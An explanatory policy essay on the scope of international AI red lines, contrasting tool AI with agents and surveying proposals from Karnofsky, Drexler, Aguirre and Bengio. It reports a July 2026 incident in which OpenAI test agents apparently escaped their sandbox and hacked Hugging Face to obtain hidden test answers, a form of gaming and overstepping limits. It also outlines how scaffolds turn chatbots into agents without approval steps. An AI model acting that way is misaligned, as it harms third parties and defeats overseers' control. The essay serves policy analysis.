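# Which AI systems international red lines should cover: dangerous systems versus tool AI

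## What international AI red lines are and why their coverage is disputed

International red lines for artificial intelligence are proposed worldwide bans on certain AI uses and behaviours. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a civil-society campaign for such an agreement, defines them as specific prohibitions on uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Red lines are therefore stricter than most regulation, which allows an activity on conditions. The usual comparison is with arms control. States already have treaties against biological and chemical weapons, and supporters of red lines want something similar for the most dangerous parts of AI.

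Supporters agree fairly well on the disasters they want to prevent, but much less on coverage, meaning which AI systems, developers and uses a red line should bind. A ban on systems that copy themselves without permission would mainly affect developers of advanced models, while a ban on AI that passes itself off as human would affect anyone who runs a customer-service chatbot. Some people therefore want red lines only for systems that could cause mass or irreversible harm, and regard worldwide control of ordinary AI tools as coercive or paternalistic. Others reply that a tool can be as dangerous as any other AI system.

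### Uses and behaviours

The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines divide red lines into limits on uses, which restrict what people and organisations may do with AI, and limits on behaviours, which restrict what a system itself can do. Their examples of forbidden uses include giving an AI system nuclear launch authority and using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. The forbidden behaviours include self-replication, where a system can copy or significantly improve itself without explicit human authorisation, and resistance to shutdown, where people cannot immediately stop a system after losing control of it.

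Whether a red line limits the uses of AI or the behaviour of AI systems determines who has to comply, and when. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by Stuart Russell and other members of an expert council, explains that a limit on uses works like other limits on human conduct, with a penalty after someone breaks the rule. A limit on behaviours falls on the developer and can take effect before release, as a design requirement. The civil-society article *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, on the OECD's AI policy site, sets out a demanding version in which developers would have to show in advance, with high confidence, that their system will not cross the line even when a user orders it to or tries to trick it. Every system covered by such a red line would need this proof, which the article concedes developers probably cannot provide for many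 current systems built on large language models.

Some harms can be classed as either a use or a behaviour. The same article treats surveillance as a use when someone deploys AI to watch public spaces, and as a behaviour when an AI agent tracks the neighbours because its owner asked it to look after security. A rule against the use binds whoever runs the cameras, while a rule against the behaviour binds the maker of every assistant that could get access to a camera.

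### Where the idea came from

Individual prohibitions predate the current debate. In 2021, UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a recommendation against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. Scientists from China and the West proposed an influential list of red lines for advanced AI in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, at the second meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The participants included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. On the second day they presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who responded enthusiastically, according to the organisers' account in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

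IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five prohibitions. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly;
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
- be able to carry out, autonomously, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
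- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could cross one of the other lines.

The scientists' prohibitions apply to any AI system ("No AI system"), from a frontier model to a program on a laptop, but they proposed registration only for models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. They did not specify in the statement how a regulator would notice a system below those thresholds that crossed a line.

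Maria Ressa, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Global Call at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. Its signatories want governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The campaign's launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), lists the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI as the organisers. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed by the launch, and the campaign now reports over 300 people and over 90 organisations.

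Over the six months after the launch the organisers held six workshops in five countries, with diplomats, company researchers and civil-society groups. They report that the same six risk domains came up every time:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over AI;
- offensive cyber capabilities;
- lethal autonomous weapons;
- mass manipulation;
- children's safety.

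The Global Call for AI Red Lines presents this as independent convergence, which is probably too generous, since the campaign convened the workshops and its own examples include all six domains. Still, the list is a reasonable guide to what people in this debate worry about.

### Where governments stand in December 2026

The organisers had hoped that states would endorse initial red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026 and define more at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July. They then wanted a General Assembly resolution or a ministerial statement by December to open the way to treaty negotiations. Governments have not agreed on red lines. The Dialogue met in Geneva in July, and the next is scheduled for May 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*.

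The most substantial political text so far is the statement in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Twenty-two leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, used it on 21 September to ask UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". The statement is not binding and does not specify any thresholds, and neither the United States nor China signed it at the launch, according to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). A day later, President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

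In November, governments and seven companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed independent assessments of AI models in a text announced in Paris. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French presidency's communiqué included neither a timetable nor sanctions. Two weeks later, in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). That year would end well after the Global Call's deadline, and a framework for managing risks does not have to prohibit anything.

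Talks on prohibitions have gone further for military uses, though slowly. On 21 November, the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, although 163 states had called for negotiations in October, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* lists the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents of a binding agreement.

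Washington and Beijing have a narrower understanding. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how this would work or who would check it. Diplomacy has not settled coverage either, since the leaders' statement of September points towards thresholds of capability while the military talks point towards particular uses.

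### What the Global Call leaves open

The campaign for red lines has deliberately left open which AI systems they should cover. The Global Call for AI Red Lines "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines", and its organisers leave exact definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. They offer ten examples, six of uses and four of behaviours, which would bind very different sets of systems. The list includes both impersonating humans, which a cheap voice-cloning program can do, and self-replication, which takes a system with enough skill and autonomy to copy itself across computers and keep itself running.

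The cyberattack example alone ranges from autonomous attacks on hardened critical infrastructure to AI that lets a novice trick people out of their passwords on a large scale. The persuasion example applies only if the system is more persuasive than human experts and someone is using it to manipulate large populations.

Russell and his colleagues at the World Economic Forum listed an even wider range of possible behavioural red lines, including self-replication, breaking into computer systems, defamation, discrimination and disclosing private information. They do not advocate all of these. They think a good red line is clear, obviously justified and the same everywhere, and they admit that some of their candidates fail these criteria, because defamation law differs between countries and whether advice on weapons is effective depends on what the user already knows.

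### The terms of the dispute

*Tool AI* is AI that serves human purposes under human direction, such as a translation program or a model that predicts protein shapes. Authors disagree about whether a tool must be narrow, lack autonomy or be limited in ability, and the physicist Anthony Aguirre uses all three properties in his definition. An *AI agent* pursues a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. For example, an agent told to fix a software bug may read the code, change it, run the tests and try again.

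A *dangerous system* is one whose own capabilities could cause mass or irreversible harm. This definition does not depend on how the system works, so it can include tools and exclude some agents. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, although bills drafted in Britain and the United States define it differently. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general.

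### Three positions on coverage

The positions below can overlap. Max Tegmark signed the Global Call, which gives a long list of examples, and he is president of the Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns for a ban that would cover only superintelligence.

Superintelligence-only coverage means that red lines ban superintelligence, restrict its precursors where necessary and leave other AI alone. A precursor is a resource, skill or research aim that brings superintelligence closer but also has ordinary uses. The campaign group ControlAI holds this position because, in the words of its *Campaign Statement*, "Many AI systems are benign. Superintelligent AI is not". In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour call for an international agreement that prohibits superintelligence and regulates and monitors what they consider its precursors, including computing power and the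 AI systems already in circulation. The ban would be narrow, but the monitoring could reach a good deal of ordinary AI. The Future of Life Institute's statement, which a signatory quotes in Stuff, calls for a prohibition "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably. Two draft agreements also target superintelligence. Article I of *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, forbids states to develop or deploy it, while the preamble includes the aim of preserving access to the benefits of other AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) concerns AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks".

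On the capability-based view, red lines should bind any system, tool or agent, that crosses a dangerous capability threshold. Such a threshold is a stated level of ability, in weapons design or hacking for example, at which a restriction begins. The Beijing scientists' lines on weapons and cyberattacks have this form, as do several of the examples of behaviours in the Global Call for AI Red Lines. A biology model with no autonomy would fall under the weapons line if it substantially helped someone design a pathogen. AI companies already work with similar thresholds. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers pledged to define levels of risk that they would deem intolerable without adequate mitigation. The Global Call also cites OpenAI's commitment to halt further development of models with critical hacking ability until it has specified good enough safeguards. Companies set these conditional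 limits for themselves, and the campaign wants states to harmonise and strengthen them.

Use-based red lines restrict what people do with AI, whatever system they use. Human rights organisations tend to favour this approach. Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) proposes red lines against biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing and systems built to manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. The organisation argues that these harms are inherent in the system's purpose, so no safeguard is sufficient, and that human rights law already obliges states and companies to respect the rights at stake. The European Union's AI Act takes much the same approach within one region, banning social scoring and certain kinds of biometric identification. Under such a rule, a police force could break the law by using a simple statistical program, while a far more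 capable model in a drug company's laboratory would not be covered.

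## What makes an AI system a tool, and how tools become agents

A red line that exempts tools needs a test for what counts as one. Four writers have proposed tests since 2012. Holden Karnofsky's depends on what happens to a system's output, Eric Drexler's on how broad its task is, Anthony Aguirre's on which abilities it combines, and Yoshua Bengio's on how its developers trained it. A chatbot can count as a tool under one test but not another. It can also stop being a tool after its release, when someone connects it to other software.

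### Karnofsky's tool and Drexler's services

Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew his contrast in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. His example of a tool was Google Maps. In the passage reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he says the program plans routes far better than he does but has no "utility" that it seeks to maximise. It scores the possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can follow the route, ignore it or change the settings.

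He then put the difference into two steps. A tool:

1. calculates which action would maximise some parameter, given the available data;
2. summarises the calculation for the user, with the likely consequences and the alternatives.

An agent does the same calculation but carries out the action in step two. *Tools versus agents* describes someone asking an AI to prevent human suffering and getting two plans, to kill everybody or to cure all diseases. A tool would show both plans to a person, who would reject the first. An agent would carry out whichever plan scored higher. Karnofsky thought programmers could keep the two steps apart in almost all existing software, so he expected even artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, to arrive as a tool.

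Under his definition, safety depends entirely on the person who reads the summary. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen lists several ways this person can fail. People check a system less as they come to trust it, and a summary can leave out a drawback that would have changed their decision. Even Google Maps is a less clear example of a tool than it seems, because so many drivers follow its directions that it changes the traffic it is meant to predict. Residents of Los Angeles and other places say it makes congestion worse.

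Drexler (2019), an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objects in *Reframing Superintelligence* to the picture of advanced AI as a single mind. Researchers had typically imagined a superintelligent system as a rational agent pursuing a goal, an idea he traces to an idealised model of human decision makers. He proposes instead a large collection of AI services. One might translate text and another might design circuits, and together they could cover as many tasks as a general intelligence without any one of them having a goal beyond its own job. A service may act without asking anyone, as long as its task has limits, whereas Karnofsky's definition excludes any system that acts. Drexler's account does not easily fit a system that only talks but will talk about anything.

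### Aguirre's three properties

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that the danger comes from a combination of autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). It defines tool AI as AI that people can control and that is not high in all three. By this standard, an auction bot that places its own bids is acceptable because it can do nothing else.

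He gives a test for a strong rating on each property:

- **Autonomy:** the system can perform many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or someone can easily make it do so.
- **Generality:** it has a wide scope, handles tasks its developers did not specifically train it for, and can learn new ones.
- **Intelligence:** it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, if it is a general system, across a broad range of tasks.

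The table applies these tests to a self-driving car, AlphaFold (Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins) and two of OpenAI's language models. Entries in italics follow from Aguirre's definitions, and the rest are his own ratings.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-driving car | Strong | Not strong | *Strong if it drives as well as an expert* |
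| AlphaFold | *Not strong* | Not strong | Strong |
| GPT-4, as a chatbot | Not strong | Strong | Not strong |
| o3, as a chatbot | *Depends on how easily someone can make it act* | *Strong* | Strong |

The self-driving car, AlphaFold and GPT-4 all count as tools. The car makes many decisions without its passengers, but only about driving. AlphaFold outperforms human experts at one task, and its results go to a scientist. GPT-4 could discuss nearly anything, but Aguirre rated it below expert level and did not consider it autonomous. GPT-4's classification as a tool is the least secure of the three. OpenAI's later model o3 already had two of the properties, and Aguirre thought that o3 with extra software might count as expert-level in mathematics, programming and some sciences.

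On Aguirre's account, the third property makes so much difference because each missing property leaves people some means of control. A narrow system has a predictable scope. A chess program may play moves that nobody foresaw, but it will only play chess. With a passive system, a person takes the action. A weak system can attempt a great deal, but human experts can still outdo it. When all three properties are strong, people lose all of these advantages. Aguirre adds that only humans have the full combination so far, and that a machine with it could replace people outright. He compares systems without the full combination to a chainsaw, which is still dangerous in careless hands, and systems with it to a pet tiger.

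His proposed rules get stricter with each strong property a system has. Developers could train a system with one strong property without permission, though a national authority might ask for a safety case (a structured argument that the risks are acceptable) before release. For a system with two, they would have to register the training and pass independent audits. For a system with all three, the authority would have to approve a safety plan before training began, and the developer would have to guarantee limits on the risk and build in an off switch that nobody can remove. Developers of three-property systems would also be liable for harm even if they were not at fault, while a system that clearly lacks one of the properties would stay under ordinary fault-based rules.

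The outright ban in this scheme depends on limits on computing power, not on the three properties. Aguirre wants definitions of banned development to be as crisp as possible, and he expects many grey areas among powerful general systems. He generally assigns tiers by counting the properties, but he would put an expert virology system in a higher tier even if it were narrow and passive. Negotiators who used his definition of tool AI in a treaty would be relying on it more than he does.

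### Bengio's non-agentic predictor

A system that only answers questions could still give answers that serve some goal of its own, and Bengio's work starts from this worry. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it. Its world model generates theories to explain data, and its inference machine uses those theories to answer questions, attaching a probability to each answer. They suggest using it to help human scientists, to check the actions that AI agents propose, and to study how to build smarter AI safely.

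Existing chatbots would not qualify as tools, even without access to other software. Developers first train them to imitate human writing, which may teach them to imitate human drives such as self-preservation, and then reward them for answers that human evaluators like. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) think both stages can produce "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. To avoid it, their paper *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* sets requirements for a predictor's data, training and deployment.

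The data must separate facts from claims. Most text enters the dataset as a record of who said what and when, and only direct measurements, proofs, completed computations and hypotheses appear as plain statements about the world. If a character in a story begs not to be switched off, the predictor should then explain the plea rather than imitate it.

Training teaches the predictor to estimate a fixed target, the probability *Pₙ(y | x)* that Bayesian reasoning would assign to a statement *y* in a context *x* after starting from prior beliefs *P₀* and updating them on the *n* items in the dataset. The predictor's estimate is written *Q(y | x)*. Most importantly, training must never favour one predictor over another because of what happened after people used its predictions. Bengio and colleagues call such training consequence-invariant. A predictor trained this way can forecast that announcing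 a bank run will lead to one, but its training has never rewarded it for causing a bank run.

At deployment, a guardrail compares the risk of giving an answer with the risk of withholding it. It works with log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*) for a harm of probability *p*, and blocks the answer when

log-odds(harm if released) − log-odds(harm if withheld) > α.

If α is log 2, for example, the system withholds any answer that would more than double the odds of harm. Any agency the product needs comes from separate code that people can inspect.

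From these requirements the researchers prove that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To get past the guardrail, such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Predictors that do this are rare among the possible ones, and training does not search for them. However, the researchers specify what the sorting of data must achieve without supplying a finished method, and they exclude misuse and honest mistakes. They also say that someone can build the predictor into an agent. Bengio's definition is the strictest of the four, but it still describes a component, which could become part of a tool or an agent.

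### Why developers turn tools into agents

Branwen's essay is the standard case against relying on tool AI. It makes an economic argument and an argument about intelligence, and the economic one has held up better.

The economic argument for turning tools into agents starts from the time that human approval takes. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the time a process takes, using AI to speed up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times faster. A trading firm whose human overseer causes half of the delay can at most double its speed by improving its software. As the software improves, the person takes up a larger share of the remaining time, so the gain from removing the person grows.

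As a tool becomes more accurate, people can come to leave more of the decisions to it. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked among the program's suggestions. By Branwen's account, from about 2007 human errors, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided who won. Customers also want results more than advice. Most drivers, for example, would rather be taken to their destination than be given directions.

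The argument about intelligence is that agents also become better at thinking. An agent can always choose to do nothing except communicate, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool, and better wherever acting helps it learn. Choosing its own data can help a learner a great deal. On a simple textbook problem, the number of examples it needs to reach an error of ε grows with 1/ε if the examples arrive at random, but only with log(1/ε) if it picks them. For an error of one per cent, that means fewer than ten examples instead of roughly a hundred, ignoring constants. Branwen's best-known illustration is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which reached professional strength by learning to predict human moves and superhuman strength by playing against itself.

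AlphaGo is an awkward example for Branwen's argument, though, because Aguirre lists it as capable, narrow and very controllable. It learned by acting, but only on a Go board, and the finished program is still a tool by Aguirre's definition. Branwen also uses "action" very broadly, to include a network's choice of which part of an image to examine closely. Such internal choices can make a system more intelligent without giving it any way to affect the world. The argument therefore shows that agent-like training is useful, but not that the most capable systems must act without approval.

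It is a greater problem for Bengio, whose predictor must learn without any feedback from the results of its predictions. Bengio and colleagues reply that probabilistic predictions can be turned into experimental designs, so scientific discovery would not need agents trained by trial and error. Their argument is theoretical, and a predictor that matched the best agents at research would be much stronger evidence. Drexler also disputes the economics. As Branwen acknowledges, Drexler expects narrow tools to win in the market despite the benefits of agency.

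### How a chatbot becomes an agent

Turning a language model into an agent takes surprisingly little work. A plain question-answering model receives text, returns text and stops. Suppose an office manager wants it to find and order ten chairs. A programmer could proceed as follows:

1. **Write instructions.** The prompt states the goal, lists the available software (a web browser and an ordering system, say) and asks the model to reply with either a command or a final answer. The output is still only text.
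2. **Connect the software.** A short conventional program, usually known as a scaffold or wrapper, reads the reply and runs the command. If the reply is a search for office chairs, the scaffold performs the search. Karnofsky's second step has changed from displaying to executing.
3. **Add a loop.** The scaffold pastes the search results into a new prompt and calls the model again. The next command can now take account of what the previous one achieved. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer or reaches a limit.
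4. **Add memory.** The scaffold saves notes and earlier results in a file and feeds the relevant parts back in, so the task can outgrow a single prompt.
5. **Remove the approvals.** The scaffold can pause before each purchase and wait for the manager to agree. Without that pause, the system places the order by itself.

The model stays the same throughout, with no retraining, and the programmer may have no connection with the company that trained it.

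Aguirre noted in early 2025 that wrappers could already turn language models into agents. He gave a 90% chance that human-level agency would come from combining existing models with known techniques, 5% that it would come from simply building larger models, and 5% from new inventions. He added that companies retrain models to use scaffolds and tools better, so commercial agents go beyond the basic method described above.

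Whether a scaffold can turn a model into a useful agent depends on the model's skill. If a task has *n* steps and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, it completes the task with probability *pⁿ*. At 97% per step, the figure Aguirre uses, a twenty-step task succeeds about half the time. At 90% it succeeds about one time in eight, and at 99.9% it almost always does. A scaffold that is useless with one model can therefore be effective with its successor. According to Aguirre, earlier chatbots stayed passive partly by design but largely because they were not competent enough to be trusted with complicated actions.

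The ability to turn a tool into an agent creates a problem for any rule that sorts systems when they are released. Two customers can use the same model, one as a chatbot and the other as an agent, and the developer may not know which is which. Aguirre addresses this by including systems that someone can *easily make* autonomous in his test for autonomy, and by limiting his legal protection for passive systems to those that remain passive "even under modest modification". Under this test, a capable general model is autonomous even if its developer offers only a chat window. The test is sound, but it would take most leading models out of the category of tools.

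### Agents in use, and the breach of July 2026

Companies now build the agents themselves. In February 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the leading developers were increasingly focused on general-purpose agents. A month later, Aguirre reported that the industry had informally named 2025 the "year of the agent". His examples included OpenAI's Deep Research, which does internet research over many steps. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI was publishing safety measures for models that work on long tasks, and agents at smaller firms could do serious hacking. TechCentral's *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* reports that Matt Suiche, an engineer at the cybersecurity company Tolmo, said his firm's agents already achieved results like those in the incident described below without the latest models.

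The incident took place in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. The company had loosened the usual safeguards to see what the models could do. According to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, the system got out of a test environment that was supposed to be isolated, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to get the hidden answers to the test.

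OpenAI's later technical report described several agents that exchanged technical information and coordinated without human direction. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that the agents were active in Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July and that OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July. The known damage was limited. The agents obtained some credentials and internal datasets and downloaded four private code repositories, but Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered its public models. OpenAI (2026) brought in outside organisations, including the evaluation group METR, to assess the models' behaviour.

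Experts disagreed about whether the agents had gone "rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that the system had done what it was asked to do, but by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the word fitted because hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task, though he did not mean that the model had developed malicious goals of its own.

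Their disagreement matters for the definition of a tool. If Woodward is right, the agents were serving the purpose people had given them, so serving human purposes is not enough to make something a tool, and people must also control how it does so. The agents took thousands of actions, and OpenAI later said it had added monitoring of an agent's whole sequence of actions, where it might previously have judged each step separately.

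The model mainly responsible for the breach was for internal research only, so a red line that covered only products on the market would have missed it. The breach is weak evidence of how often ordinary commercial agents misbehave, because OpenAI had asked for hacking and reduced the safeguards.

### What it would take to keep systems tool-like

Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the commercial pressure to remain. Aguirre and Bengio think design and law can withstand that pressure.

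Aguirre wants people to make the important decisions and wants guarantees for whatever the system does alone. By a guarantee he means a probability of failure and a reason to believe that number, which engineers already provide in other safety-critical fields. The best reason would be a mathematical proof, for instance that a person can always shut the system down. In 2025 he considered such proofs feasible for short programs and simple properties, and he hoped that AI would extend them to scaffolds and eventually to AI models. Developers could also deliberately train models to plan poorly, or build question-answering systems that avoid questions about what to do. He admits that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous, because greatly increasing one of his three properties tends to increase the others.

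Bengio and colleagues list several ways to restrict an agent: limit its knowledge to one field, limit its actions, let it plan only a short time ahead, or have a trustworthy non-agentic AI check each action. The automated check is the most promising answer to Branwen's argument about money, because it could work at machine speed and avoid most of the delay that human approval causes. But it would give up the human review of plans before they are carried out, which Karnofsky cared about, and safety would depend on how accurately the checking system predicted harm.

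Aguirre's liability rules are meant to weaken the incentive to build agents. If a company had to pay for all the harm done by a system with all three properties, a slower system with a person in charge might be the better investment. To qualify for the lighter rules, the developer would have to convince an approved auditor that the system was passive. To check this properly, the auditor would need to test the system with a scaffold added, and test it again as scaffolds improved.

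This would work best for models that stay on their developer's own servers, where the developer can see how customers use them and cut off access. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can run the model in a loop and remove the steps that require human approval. Aguirre advises regulators to assume that people will remove every safeguard they can from widely available models. A promise that a published model will stay passive is therefore credible only if the model is too weak or too narrow to make a useful agent. The law would also have to cover agents that companies run internally.

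The pressure Branwen describes comes from competition, which gives some support to an international rule. A company or an army that keeps people in charge of each decision falls behind a rival that does not, and a shared rule would remove the rival's advantage. But to keep tools from becoming agents, governments everywhere would have to regulate scaffolds and permissions as well as models, and a scaffold can be a short program on an office computer. People who want narrow red lines therefore have good reason to define them by both agency and the harm a system could do once someone has made it an agent.

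## The case for limiting red lines to dangerous systems

People who favour narrow red lines would ban only AI systems that could cause mass or irreversible harm. Some of their five main arguments support a ban on superintelligence alone, while others apply equally to a tool with a dangerous ability.

### Irreversible harm that crosses borders

Most law lets people take risks and deals with the results afterwards. If a product injures someone, a court can award damages and the manufacturer can fix the next version. This works only if society can recover from the first failure and each country can protect its people with its own rules. The first argument is that governments need a worldwide ban only where neither condition holds, and that few AI systems could cause such harm.

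Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, argues that superintelligence would threaten every country wherever someone built it, so a government that banned it only at home would still be exposed. He makes this argument in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, a September 2026 article for the British broadcaster LBC.

However, other systems could also cause irreversible harm across borders. Nobody could recall an engineered pathogen, and a narrow biology model might help to make one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, gives an example from well below superintelligence. He fears that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. These agents would be more capable versions of those that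 broke into Hugging Face. The argument from irreversible, cross-border harm is a good reason to limit red lines to certain harms, but not to exempt a tool that could cause them.

### A short list that rivals could accept

A government will most readily accept a ban on technology that it fears in its own hands as well as in its rival's. Each further item on the list of red lines gives some government a reason to refuse. A state that watches its citizens with AI, for example, might sign a treaty against superintelligence but not one that also banned mass surveillance.

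In February 2026, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a former Labour minister, made the case for agreement in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. He argues that countries racing for military superintelligence could lose control of their own forces, which none of them wants. He points to the nuclear treaty of the 1980s and to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 98% of countries have ratified. Miotti adds in the online magazine Persuasion that no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, developing a technology that could overpower any government's security forces. Washington and Beijing have both accepted a similarly narrow principle, that AI should not make the decision to launch nuclear weapons.

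But even a short list would include superintelligence, which governments may value most. Hunt concedes that the major military powers have a clear incentive to use it for a decisive advantage. A government has a strong reason to sign if it expects to lose control of superintelligence, but much less reason if it expects to keep control and gain that advantage. The chemical weapons treaty is also a doubtful precedent, because armies had decades of experience with those weapons before they gave them up. Agreement probably depends less on the length of the list than on whether rival governments share the same view of the danger.

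### A few developers to check

Miotti thinks states could check whether others are obeying a treaty, because advanced AI needs a large industrial base with only a few suppliers. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print them, and Nvidia designs most of them. The largest data centres use as much power as a small city and are visible from space. The Federation of American Scientists tracked the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates using free satellite images. Nobody could monitor every programmer with a laptop this way.

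Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how inspectors could check that nobody is carrying out a forbidden training run:

1. Inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras so that none can leave unnoticed.
2. Each data centre keeps a register of the work its chips do.
3. A verifier repeats some of that work in a data centre that both sides trust, to see whether the register is accurate.
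4. The operator shows that the chip-hours still unaccounted for are too few for a forbidden run.

Inspectors could also restrict the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for instance, could have fast internal links and very slow external ones, so it could run a model to answer users' questions but could not usefully contribute to a large training run.

The same researchers also supply the best objection. Large training runs take place in a few huge data centres today because nobody has a reason to hide them. Under a ban, a cheating state might spread the work over many sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each, and inspectors might then have to monitor fairly small data centres too. Most of the methods also need years of research. Miotti admits that better algorithms and chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years, and concludes that governments should hurry.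 The same trend is a reason to doubt that a narrow ban can stay easy to verify, because as the necessary equipment shrinks, inspectors must either check more ordinary computing or miss more violations.

### Keeping useful tools

Campaigners often say that medicine and science would lose very little from a ban on superintelligence. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes several signatories of the Future of Life Institute's call for a ban. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, says many people want powerful AI tools for science, medicine and productivity, but not machines designed to replace them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari considers superintelligence unnecessary because controllable tools can deliver the benefits more safely. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*,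 a Labour politician's article in LabourList, proposes making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal and letting "specialised and tool-like AI" thrive.

This is a strong argument against controlling all AI, but it is harder to say whether a ban on superintelligence would sacrifice so little. AlphaFold shows that a narrow program can transform a scientific field, but other advances may need systems that can work across many fields. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he has in mind the equivalent of a country of geniuses in a data centre. Delay matters to him personally because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right about what such systems can do, a long ban would lead to deaths that they could have prevented.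 Supporters of a ban can reply that the risk is worse, but they would still have to acknowledge the harm to patients.

### The cost of banning too early

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, of the French Center for AI Safety, helped to organise the Global Call for AI Red Lines, but he accepts that some red lines could do more harm than good. For example, he now thinks that trying to ban models at the level of GPT-3 would probably have been a mistake. Caution about GPT-3 seemed reasonable on the evidence of the time, and OpenAI had been afraid to release the weights of GPT-2. Segerie does not want campaigners to warn of danger too soon, because people may ignore the next warning.

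Something similar happened in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, regrets having been glad the letter existed. He says opponents have used it for years to mock anyone who warns about advanced AI, including people who never wanted that pause. Amodei argues that researchers could not have done much with the extra time, because the models of 2023 had little ability to deceive people or act in the world. Using them to study the dangers of later systems would, he says, have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

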